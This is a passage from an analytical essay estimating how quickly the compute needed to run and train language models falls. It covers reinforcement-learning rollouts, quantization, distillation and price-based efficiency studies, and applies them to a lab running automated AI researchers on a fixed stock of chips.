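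Overtraining is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose that running a model over its lifetime takes ten times as much compute as training it, and that cutting its inference compute by a factor of k multiplies its training compute by k^1.5. If the original training run is one unit of compute, the total is k^1.5 + 10/k, which is lowest when k is about 2.1. Training then takes 3.1 units instead of 1, inference takes 4.7 instead of 10, and the total falls from 11 to 7.8. Any further overtraining would add more training compute than it saved on inference. So a lab can cut inference compute by a factor of about two this way, but it cannot repeat the gain every year unless it keeps running each model more than the last.

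The extra training is part of the final run, so it counts toward neither researcher nor experiment compute, but it uses chips that could have done other work. It can also increase the compute that experiments need. In this example, a near-frontier experiment would take 3.1 times as much compute if it stayed at a fixed fraction of the final run, even as the compute needed to run each researcher fell by a factor of 2.1.

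Distillation is much more worthwhile once a lab has trained a teacher model. For Lightning, it took only around 2 percent of the teacher's pretraining compute. Tadepalli notes that distillation and overtraining both use training compute to save on inference, so a fall in the price of inference can partly reflect more spending on training.

### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. At each step, it receives a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems, and generates several answers, called rollouts, to each. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. It then copies the new weights to the chips that generate text before the next step begins.

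Rollouts usually take most of the time in each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49 percent on a workload with fairly short answers and 58 percent on a version with longer reasoning. It also cites earlier measurements of about 70, 85 and more than 90 percent. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found 65 to 72 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that the share rose above 70 percent when answers could be longer than 8,000 tokens.

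The length of the answers explains much of this variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. In the short first stage, generation took 37 percent of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 23 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. In the second stage, which involved long reasoning, it took 81 and 87 percent. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours in all, and the other training stages used 327. Generation therefore took roughly 70 percent of the project's GPU-hours, excluding the original pretraining of the existing models it built on.

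Rollouts can take a much larger share of time than of arithmetic, because a few very long answers can delay a whole step. In one *EfficientRollout* (2026) measurement, half the answers were finished within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. Most of the generating capacity was idle by then. For a lab with a fixed number of chips, time is the relevant measure if the idle chips can't be used for other work. *SortedRL* (2026) estimates that rollouts can take 70 percent of computational resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens.

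Many labs avoid some of the waiting by generating and training at the same time on separate chips. The model then has to train on answers from a slightly older version of itself. Iso and colleagues tested this arrangement with 12 groups of chips for generation and 4 for training, so generation used three quarters of the hardware.

Nearly all these measurements come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the largest models. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the share also depends on the task, the number of answers per task and the resources needed to score them.

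### The carry-over formula

Let φ be the fraction of an experiment's cost that goes to generation. If generation becomes x times cheaper and nothing else changes, the cost of the experiment falls from 1 to

(1 − φ) + φ / x

With x = 4 and φ = 0.7, the cost falls to 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.475, which makes the experiment 2.1 times cheaper. With φ = 0.2, it falls to 0.85, and the experiment is only 1.2 times cheaper.

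The table applies the formula to the lab with 10,000 chips. The number of researchers per experiment in that lab rose from 50 to 200, assuming that experiments included no generation.

| Share of generation (φ) | Experiment gets cheaper by, if x = 4 | Most it could get cheaper by, however large x is | Researchers per experiment, if x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 200 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 170 |
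| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.3 times | 95 |
| 1 | 4.0 times | No limit | 50 |

Iso and colleagues use a formula of the same form, and their results fit it well. In one run, generation took 66 percent of each step before they made it 1.77 times faster. The formula predicts that the whole step would become 1.40 times faster, and they measured 1.41.

As generation becomes more efficient, further improvements carry over less to experiments. After the fourfold improvement, an experiment that began with φ = 0.7 uses only 37 percent of its compute for generation, so another fourfold improvement reduces its total compute by a factor of only 1.4. Longer answers can raise generation's share again. In one of Iso and colleagues' runs, generation time rose sharply over the first 100 steps because the model learned to reason at greater length.

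The formula also shows how rollouts affect the efficiency gap. Suppose that researchers get cheaper to run at a rate of i log points per year, generation within experiments at a rate of g, and the rest of the training at a rate of u. Over a short period, the cost of an experiment falls at the weighted average φg + (1 − φ)u. If g equals i, the gap is

i − φi − (1 − φ)u = (1 − φ)(i − u)

With illustrative values of i = 1.4 and u = 0.7, the gap is 0.7 log points per year if experiments contain no generation, and 0.2 if φ is 0.7. Rollouts reduce the gap without changing its sign. But g can be lower than i, because some methods that make researchers more efficient to run help rollouts less or not at all.

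### Quantized rollouts

Labs usually generate rollouts with software built for serving and update the weights with separate training software. The learning method assumes that the model it is updating generated the rollouts. If the generating copy uses 8-bit numbers and the learning copy uses 16-bit numbers, the two copies assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the differences add up over a long rollout.

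Xi and colleagues found that combining 8-bit rollouts with 16-bit learning can ruin a training run. It worked about as well as using 16 bits for both when answers were shorter than 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens it quickly fell behind, and at 16,000 accuracy collapsed after only 20 steps. It also did worse on tasks that were hard for the model, where reinforcement learning can help most.

One remedy is to weight each token to correct for the difference. If the learning copy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the generating copy 0.5, the token counts 1.2 times as much. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a maximum weight of 2 and answers of up to 20,000 tokens. Training with 8-bit rollouts then closely matched training with 16-bit ones, while accuracy dropped noticeably without the correction. The 8-bit rollouts were 10 to 20 percent faster for a dense model with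 8 billion parameters and 30 to 50 percent faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also send a token to different experts in the two copies. The mismatch grew during training even when Qiu and colleagues used 16 bits for both. Using 8 bits for rollouts added to the mismatch, but leaving the router, which chooses the experts, unquantized prevented most of that increase.

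Xi and colleagues instead used 8 bits in the same way for both generating and learning. This reduced the accuracy loss from more than 5 percent to about 1 percent. It made rollouts up to 1.33 times as fast for a model with 32 billion parameters, and whole steps 1.16 times as fast for one with 8 billion.

However, *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 8-bit learning can cause a different failure, usually after about 100 steps. To keep updates small, the learning method stops pushing down a token's probability once it has fallen to 80 percent of its earlier value. 8-bit arithmetic introduces rounding errors into both the old and the new probability, and the relative error in their ratio is 1.7 to 2.9 times as large as in either one. The computed ratio can therefore fall below 80 percent when the true ratio has not. This happened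 mostly in garbled answers, so training failed to suppress them and they became more common.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by calculating the ratios in 16 bits every 20 steps and adjusting the cutoffs to match. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters then performed about as well as with 16-bit training, at up to 1.5 times the throughput. In the same study, 8-bit rollouts with 16-bit learning stayed stable at 16,000 tokens when used with the weighting method. At least in some settings, then, 8-bit learning is not needed to avoid the collapse that Xi and colleagues observed.

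Rollouts in 4 bits can also work. In *QATFactory* (2026), they cut generation from 37.5 to 28.3 seconds per step and made the whole process 1.23 times as fast. The resulting 4-bit model averaged 50.8 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 52.1 percent for a 16-bit model and 48.1 percent for a model trained in 16 bits and quantized afterward. In *TRACE* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters averaged 75.3 with 4-bit rollouts, compared with 74.9 for the 16-bit version and at most 71.4 for versions quantized after training.

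A lab that plans to run its AI researchers in 4 bits has a good reason to use 4-bit rollouts in training, with the side benefit that reinforcement learning costs less. In *DeepSeek-V4*, rollouts use the same 4-bit weights as serving, so the model behaves the same way in both.

The speedups are still smaller than in serving. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super produced 2.43 times as many tokens per chip, while generation in *QATFactory* became only 1.32 times as fast. Differences in models and workloads may account for much of the gap. But in rollouts, the software also has to quantize the weights again at every step, because training changes them. Xi and colleagues note that careful calibration can take tens of minutes even for an 8-billion-parameter model, too long to repeat at every step.

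### Speculative rollouts and other savings

Speculative decoding avoids the mismatch problem because it leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Iso and colleagues found that it made generation 1.54 times as fast for a model that could already reason and 1.77 times as fast for one that was just learning to. Whole training steps were 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, respectively, and accuracy changed over training in almost the same way with and without it.

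It works especially well at the end of a step, when only a few long answers are unfinished and much of the chips' arithmetic capacity is idle.

But the draft model has to predict the output of a model that keeps changing. A draft model trained on general conversations sped up the reasoning model's generation by only 1.19 times, compared with 1.53 times for one trained on the tasks in question. Drafting five tokens instead of three made the reasoning model's generation slower than it was without any drafting.

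The benefit was smaller when generation and training ran at the same time, with steps becoming 1.24 times as fast, because much of the generation time already overlapped with training. A lab could gain more by moving some of the generating chips to other work. If the number of chips needed for generation falls by a factor of 1.54, the 12 groups of chips used for generation in that test shrink to about 8, and the whole experiment fits on 12 groups instead of 16. Using a simulation, Iso and colleagues project that combining speculative decoding with simultaneous generation and training could, in the best case, make training 2.5 times as fast for a model with 235 billion parameters.

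Reusing cached context also helps with rollouts, especially when an agent takes many turns. But Gholipour and colleagues point out that a cache is valid only for the weights that produced it. A server can reuse cached instructions for as long as the model stays the same, while reinforcement learning has to recompute them after each update.

Other savings reduce the compute that experiments need without helping AI researchers. If a model always or never solves a problem, all its answers get the same score and it learns nothing from comparing them. Gholipour and colleagues describe GRESO, a method that predicts which problems will be useless and skips them. It needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts and made training twice as fast. Another method, MoPPS, cut the number of rollouts by 75 to 79 percent. These methods raise training efficiency but not inference efficiency, so they narrow the gap. Their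 gains may not combine with savings on generating each rollout, since only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey are reported to reduce both the compute per rollout and the number of rollouts needed.

### Tests and synthetic data

Testing a model on benchmarks is almost entirely inference, so φ is close to 1. The weights do not change during a test, and nobody is waiting for individual answers, so a lab can use large batches. But a model with a new architecture may lack a suitable draft model, and quantizing it could hide the small difference in quality that the experiment is meant to detect.

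Cheaper inference has not always made tests cheaper, because newer models generate more text. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even though the price of a given level of performance fell quickly. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning costs may follow the same trend as testing costs, since both involve long reasoning.

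Producing synthetic training data is also nearly all inference. The model that generates the data has usually finished training, so the lab can quantize it, pair it with a draft model or replace it with a distilled version. NVIDIA's 2.49-fold saving on translating training text, for example, is a serving improvement that carries over in full to this part of an experiment.

How much of the saving carries over depends on a lab's mix of experiments, which outsiders do not know. Suppose half of experiment compute goes to pretraining with φ = 0, 30 percent to reinforcement learning with φ = 0.7, and 20 percent to tests and synthetic data with φ = 1. The average φ is then 0.41. Cutting the compute needed for generation by a factor of 4 would cut the compute needed for the same set of experiments by a factor of 1.44. On a log scale, about a quarter of the saving carries over.

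### Distilling the researchers

Most experiments cannot use the smaller model that a lab gets by distilling its AI researchers. A pretraining experiment trains a new model from scratch, so using a smaller model as the researcher does not reduce the compute it needs. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts have to come from the model in training, because the purpose is to improve that model's own answers. For the same reason, a lab cannot save compute by sending the easy tasks to a smaller model. A lab could run the whole experiment on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the larger one.

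Distilled models can still help with experiments by scoring answers or writing synthetic data. Otherwise, the savings apply only to the AI researchers. In the earlier example of a long agent session, they could make the session 19 times cheaper for a lab that already reused cached context. Distillation contributed a factor of 4.6, and speculative decoding and 4-bit weights together contributed a factor of about 4.

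If rollouts sped up by that full factor of 4, which is more than any speedup measured above, and φ = 0.7, the same compute could run 2.1 times as many reinforcement learning experiments or 19 times as many AI researchers. If the split of compute between the two stayed fixed, the number of researchers per experiment would rise about ninefold.

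## Estimating how fast running a model gets cheaper

A lab can introduce most of these techniques only once, so a 19-fold saving is not a yearly rate. The ideal way to find the yearly rate would be to track how much compute a lab needs each year for the same piece of research. Outsiders can't do that, so they estimate it from the prices companies charge for running their models.

### From prices to inference efficiency

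The price of having a model do a task is a product of three factors:

price of a task = compute needed × cost of a unit of compute × markup

Inference efficiency depends only on the compute needed to run a model. If prices fall because chips got cheaper or competition reduced profit margins, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't run any more AI researchers. In log points, the growth rate of inference efficiency is the rate at which prices fall, minus the rate at which compute gets cheaper, minus the rate at which markups shrink.

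Gundlach and colleagues come closest to doing this calculation. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and always used the cheapest provider's price. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running each benchmark. They counted each price change as a new data point, so 93 models gave them 138 points for GPQA Diamond. For SWE-bench Verified they had only 19 models.

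They then dropped every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not choose it. To the rest they fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is the date in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the top of the scale, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. For GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. The factor was 11.7 for the mock AIME and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, although the 90 percent interval for SWE-bench Verified is 0.7 to 32, which doesn't rule out a rise in costs.

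### Removing markups and hardware gains

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models to remove the effect of markups. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models and sell access, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers then divided the result by the yearly fall in the cost of computing power.

| Yearly factor (log points in brackets) | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
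|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 (1.67) | 11.7 (2.46) |
| Shrinking markups (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.2 (0.14) | 2.5 (0.91) |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 (0.36) | 1.4 (0.36) |
| Remainder | 3.2 (1.17) | 3.3 (1.19) |

The remainder is the estimate of how fast inference efficiency grows. For GPQA Diamond it is 3.22 times a year, which means the compute needed for a given score halves about every seven months. The estimates from the two benchmarks are close, even though their raw price falls differ by a factor of two. Each estimate is imprecise, however. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.54 to 6.75, so the halving time could be from about four months to a year and a half.

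The hardware correction is also open to question. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, so they divide by 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. But their source is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would raise the estimate from 3.22 to about 3.5.

A larger error may go the other way, because the correction counts arithmetic operations per dollar, while generating text depends heavily on memory speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. New chips had therefore improved about 1.8 times more for running agents than for 8-bit arithmetic. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, and chip prices had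 not risen to match, inference efficiency would have grown only about 1.8 times a year. This is very uncertain, because the two estimates cover different years.

The result also depends on excluding models that an earlier model had beaten. With every open-weight model included, the GPQA Diamond factor after the hardware correction is 0.85, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.70, so the data show no clear progress. The mock AIME factor falls to 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues think that developers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. A lab can pick the best model available, so the filtered estimate is more relevant to it. But filtering by benchmark cost favors models that do unusually well on that benchmark, which may not be equally good value for doing research.

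Tadepalli's main evidence on inference efficiency is the figure of 1.17 log points. He gives it only half the weight in his baseline, and gives the other half to estimates of training efficiency, because the figure comes from a small group of open-weight models over a short period.

### Faster at high scores

How fast prices fall depends on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. These figures include the effects of hardware and markups. Markups can't explain the whole pattern, because prices of open-weight models also fell faster at higher scores. However, prices in the group scoring 40 to 60 percent dropped suddenly, while prices of open-weight models did not, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition caused the drop.

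The upper end seems more relevant to a lab that automates its research, since research is among the hardest tasks it gives its models. But the price of a new capability may include a temporary premium, in which case part of the rapid fall in price comes from the premium disappearing.

A larger study found a similar slowdown as capabilities age. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full analysis, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, uses data since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each point in time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

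In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. This is much faster than average because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The rate starts at about 75-fold a year and drops to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

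The 13-fold figure measures the fall in what users pay, which includes the effects of cheaper hardware and shrinking markups. Dividing it by the factors in the table above gives 7.9-fold if markups shrank as they did for GPQA Diamond, and 3.7-fold if they shrank as they did for the mock AIME. The rate for two-year-old capabilities should contain less of the early premium. Correcting that rate for hardware alone gives about 3.3-fold a year, almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The match could be a coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks, but it suggests that their results differ less than the 13-fold and 3-fold figures imply.

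Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* puts the raw fall in cost lower, at roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to do some job costs $50,000 to run, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring the cost down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

### Cost per token and cost per task

An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that prices at a fixed level of performance fell much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues say their own estimates are lower partly because Cottier's data began in April 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and included far fewer models per benchmark.

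The main difference in method is that Cottier and colleagues tracked the price per token. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can be cheap per token but expensive per task. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much as the old one's but it needs four times as many, the cost of the task falls only 2.5-fold. An automated researcher has to finish its task, so only the 2.5-fold saving counts toward inference efficiency, and the price per token would overstate it. Roodman's 13-fold estimate avoids this error because it is based on the cost per question.

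Small samples also make the estimated rate sensitive to how an analyst fits a line to the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) applied three kinds of regression to results from Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark. If all the scatter around the trend comes from costs, the halving time is 2.43 months, which would be a fall of about 31-fold over a full year. If it all comes from dates, the halving time is 1.03 months, or about 3,200-fold a year. Splitting the scatter between the two gives 1.41 months, or about 365-fold a year.

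### Lower estimates

Measuring energy avoids the problem of markups. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) found that models became 3.1 times more energy-efficient between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. Gundlach and colleagues present this as similar to their own result of about 3-fold a year, but a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year. That is close to the price fall in their lowest-scoring group, a comparison they make later in their paper. *Intelligence per Watt* looked at models that run on local devices, which may have improved at a different pace from the large models a lab would use as researchers.

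*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds an even lower rate, measuring prices much as a national statistics office might for computers. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, then uses a regression to estimate how the price of a given capability changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by 0.51 log points a year (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent. This quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

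| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | 13 | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | 5.3 to 11.7 on the two larger samples | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | The same, corrected for hardware | 3.2 to 3.3 | 1.2 |
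| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Energy efficiency on constant hardware | About 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Zhu | Typical price per token at a fixed capability | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Zhu's rate is much lower partly because his index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value, while the threshold studies follow the cheapest model at each level. A lab can use the cheapest model, so his average probably understates what it could gain. But even the price of the cheapest models in his data fell more slowly than in the threshold studies. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. That is weak evidence against Roodman's result, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data.

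### Training for the benchmark

If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, its score rises without the model getting better at other work. When the model is small and cheap, the price of that score appears to fall. Zhu looked for this contamination in the ten benchmarks that tie his capability scale together. He could run his main test on very few of them, but he ran a backup test on nine, and six showed signs of contamination.

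Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it narrowed the differences between them. The estimated price fall shrank by 0.40 or 0.51 log points a year under two of his three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the reduction was 0.17 and not clearly different from zero. If contamination matters as much for GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, estimates from those benchmarks are also too high. This bias would be especially misleading for automated research, where labs want answers to questions that aren't in any benchmark.

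Estimates based on short exam questions miss most of the one-time saving from reusing context. Gundlach and colleagues left reused context out of their cost for GPQA Diamond, where it makes little difference. It matters far more for SWE-bench Verified, but they had no old prices for reused context, so they used current prices throughout.

Companies can also serve a model more efficiently without lowering its price. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell by only 0.07 log points a year. A lab that runs its own models would benefit immediately from better serving software, whatever it charged its customers.

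### The best models cost more to run

While any given score became cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once if, as in their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it. The best score then costs 10 times as much as before. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier describes the same pattern and attributes it to reasoning models, which often do better the longer they reason.

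Part of the apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the models that Gundlach and colleagues kept after filtering improved by 1.30 logits a year, enough to go from 50 to 79 percent. With the cost of running the benchmark held fixed, they improved by 0.68 logits a year, enough to go from 50 to 66 percent. The gap between the two rates was smaller on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run, may have helped more on those two benchmarks.

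This matters for a lab that always uses its best model for research. Suppose it has 5,000 automated researchers. After a year of 3.22-fold growth in inference efficiency, the same chips could run about 16,000 researchers of the same quality. But if the lab switches to a new model that takes three times as much compute per task, it can run only about 1,700. The lab would presumably switch only if it expected more from 1,700 better researchers than from 16,000 of the old kind, but multiplying last year's workforce by 3.22 would still overestimate the number of researchers by almost a factor of ten.

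A lab could use both, with the best model planning experiments and cheaper ones writing code. Its number of researchers would then grow at a rate between these extremes, depending on how much of the work needs the best model.

### Distillation and the supply of better teachers

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the estimate of about 3-fold a year and argues that distillation explains most of it. As the best models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then pass levels of performance that once required a much larger model.

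A commenter objected that distillation should raise efficiency only once, because small models get much better when labs first adopt it, but after that the gap between small and large models stays the same as both improve. Byrnes replied with an example in which one person distills Anthropic's Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills the better Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. The compute needed for that score would then have fallen by a factor of 2.5 without any improvement in distillation. The commenter accepted this for a fixed model size, but did not accept how Byrnes divides progress between data and algorithms.

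Zhu's data fit this explanation. The fall in his index came in the months when new models appeared, with half of the total in February and September 2025. Almost none of it came from price cuts on existing models. New models in the months with the largest changes included OpenAI's o3-mini and the "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Developers rarely disclose how they made such models, so the timing does not prove that distillation was responsible. Better architectures or training data might also have improved the smaller models.

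Distillation would also produce the rapid early fall that Roodman and Bye found, since small models can reach a new level soon after a large one does. A temporary price premium would produce the same pattern, so we can't use this pattern to decide between the two explanations.

If Byrnes is right, the growth of inference efficiency depends on a steady supply of better large models. If frontier training stalled, a lab could keep shrinking its existing models for a while, but each reduction would lose more quality than the last. Epoch AI expects that models below some number of parameters are too small for a given capability. Better serving software could not sustain the growth indefinitely either, because, as Byrnes points out, a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a weight cannot take up less than one bit.

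A fixed stock of chips would slow frontier training even if it did not stop it. Large models have improved partly because labs trained them with more compute each year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent (range 31 to 71 percent) of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and more training compute for the rest. Suppose that better teachers account for all of the growth in inference efficiency, 1.17 log points (3.2-fold) a year, and that without extra training compute the teachers would improve at 46 percent of their former pace. Inference efficiency would then grow by about 0.54 log points (1.7-fold) a year. The range of 31 to 71 percent gives 1.4- to 2.3-fold.

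These figures are only illustrative, because serving improvements also contribute and automated researchers might find better algorithms faster than people have. But they show how an estimate based on years of rapid compute growth could be too high for a lab with a fixed set of chips. Such a lab would have to get better teacher models mainly through more efficient training, so if training efficiency improved more slowly, inference efficiency eventually would too.

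## Estimating how fast training gets cheaper, and comparing the two

For a lab with a fixed stock of chips, more efficient training would mean both better teacher models and more experiments. Training efficiency is easier to estimate than inference efficiency in one respect, because researchers can often calculate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it trained on, without using prices. But they have to decide which models count as equally good, and different decisions have produced estimates of how fast training efficiency improves that range from 0.09 to 2.3 log points a year.

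### Compute for a fixed result

One method is to pick a score and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. Few models reach the same score, so a single pair can distort the rate. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 240-million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

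The other method fits an equation to many models at once. An earlier study that Ho co-led, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*, starts from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Training compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the sum of the two factors' growth rates. If one factor doubled every 24 months and the other every 12, that compute would halve every 8 months.

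"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85), or about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026, which is almost the same rate, at 0.94 log points a year.

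Ho and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Labs used more compute over the same years in which their methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fitted rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but the data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. The equation also assumes that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. In his Epoch AI post, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that it could bias the rate in either direction. The true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

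### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The oldest design was the LSTM, the standard architecture for language models until the Transformer replaced it after 2017. They also trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" one without four later refinements.

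The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement over the LSTM, meaning that its advantage grows with training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. By contrast, the retro and modern Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate as each other.

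Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to the Transformer cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 352. The other scale-dependent change, the move to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule that favored larger models and less text, cuts it by a factor of 3.7. All other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.6, which includes an estimate of 2 for mixtures of experts that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. The total is about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 0.74 log points a year. Without the two scale-dependent changes, the rate is 0.09 log points a year.

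The total is very uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent moves the total to 485 or 35,860, though the share that comes from scale-dependent changes is more stable.

The figure of 0.09 also understates what a lab with fixed compute would have gained over those years. Replacing the LSTM would have cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 77, even if training runs had stayed at their 2017 size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the study to calculate the gain with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. It finds a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, which is a doubling about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months for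 labs whose training runs kept growing. The gain at fixed compute equals 0.64 log points a year, but nearly all of it comes from replacing the LSTM, which a lab can do only once.

Forethought also suspects that mixtures of experts are scale-dependent. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If they are scale-dependent, the total gain was larger than 3,360-fold, but the part that doesn't depend on scale was only about 1.3-fold over eleven years.

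The measured rate also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing its methods. Its training efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A lab needs last year's methods as the baseline to work out how many more experiments its chips can run this year than last, but nearly every published long-run figure uses a much older baseline.

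### How much comes from better data

A fixed loss on a fixed body of text is a poor measure of improvements in training data, because better data mainly helps models answer questions and do tasks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text meant to teach models the skills they want.

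In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

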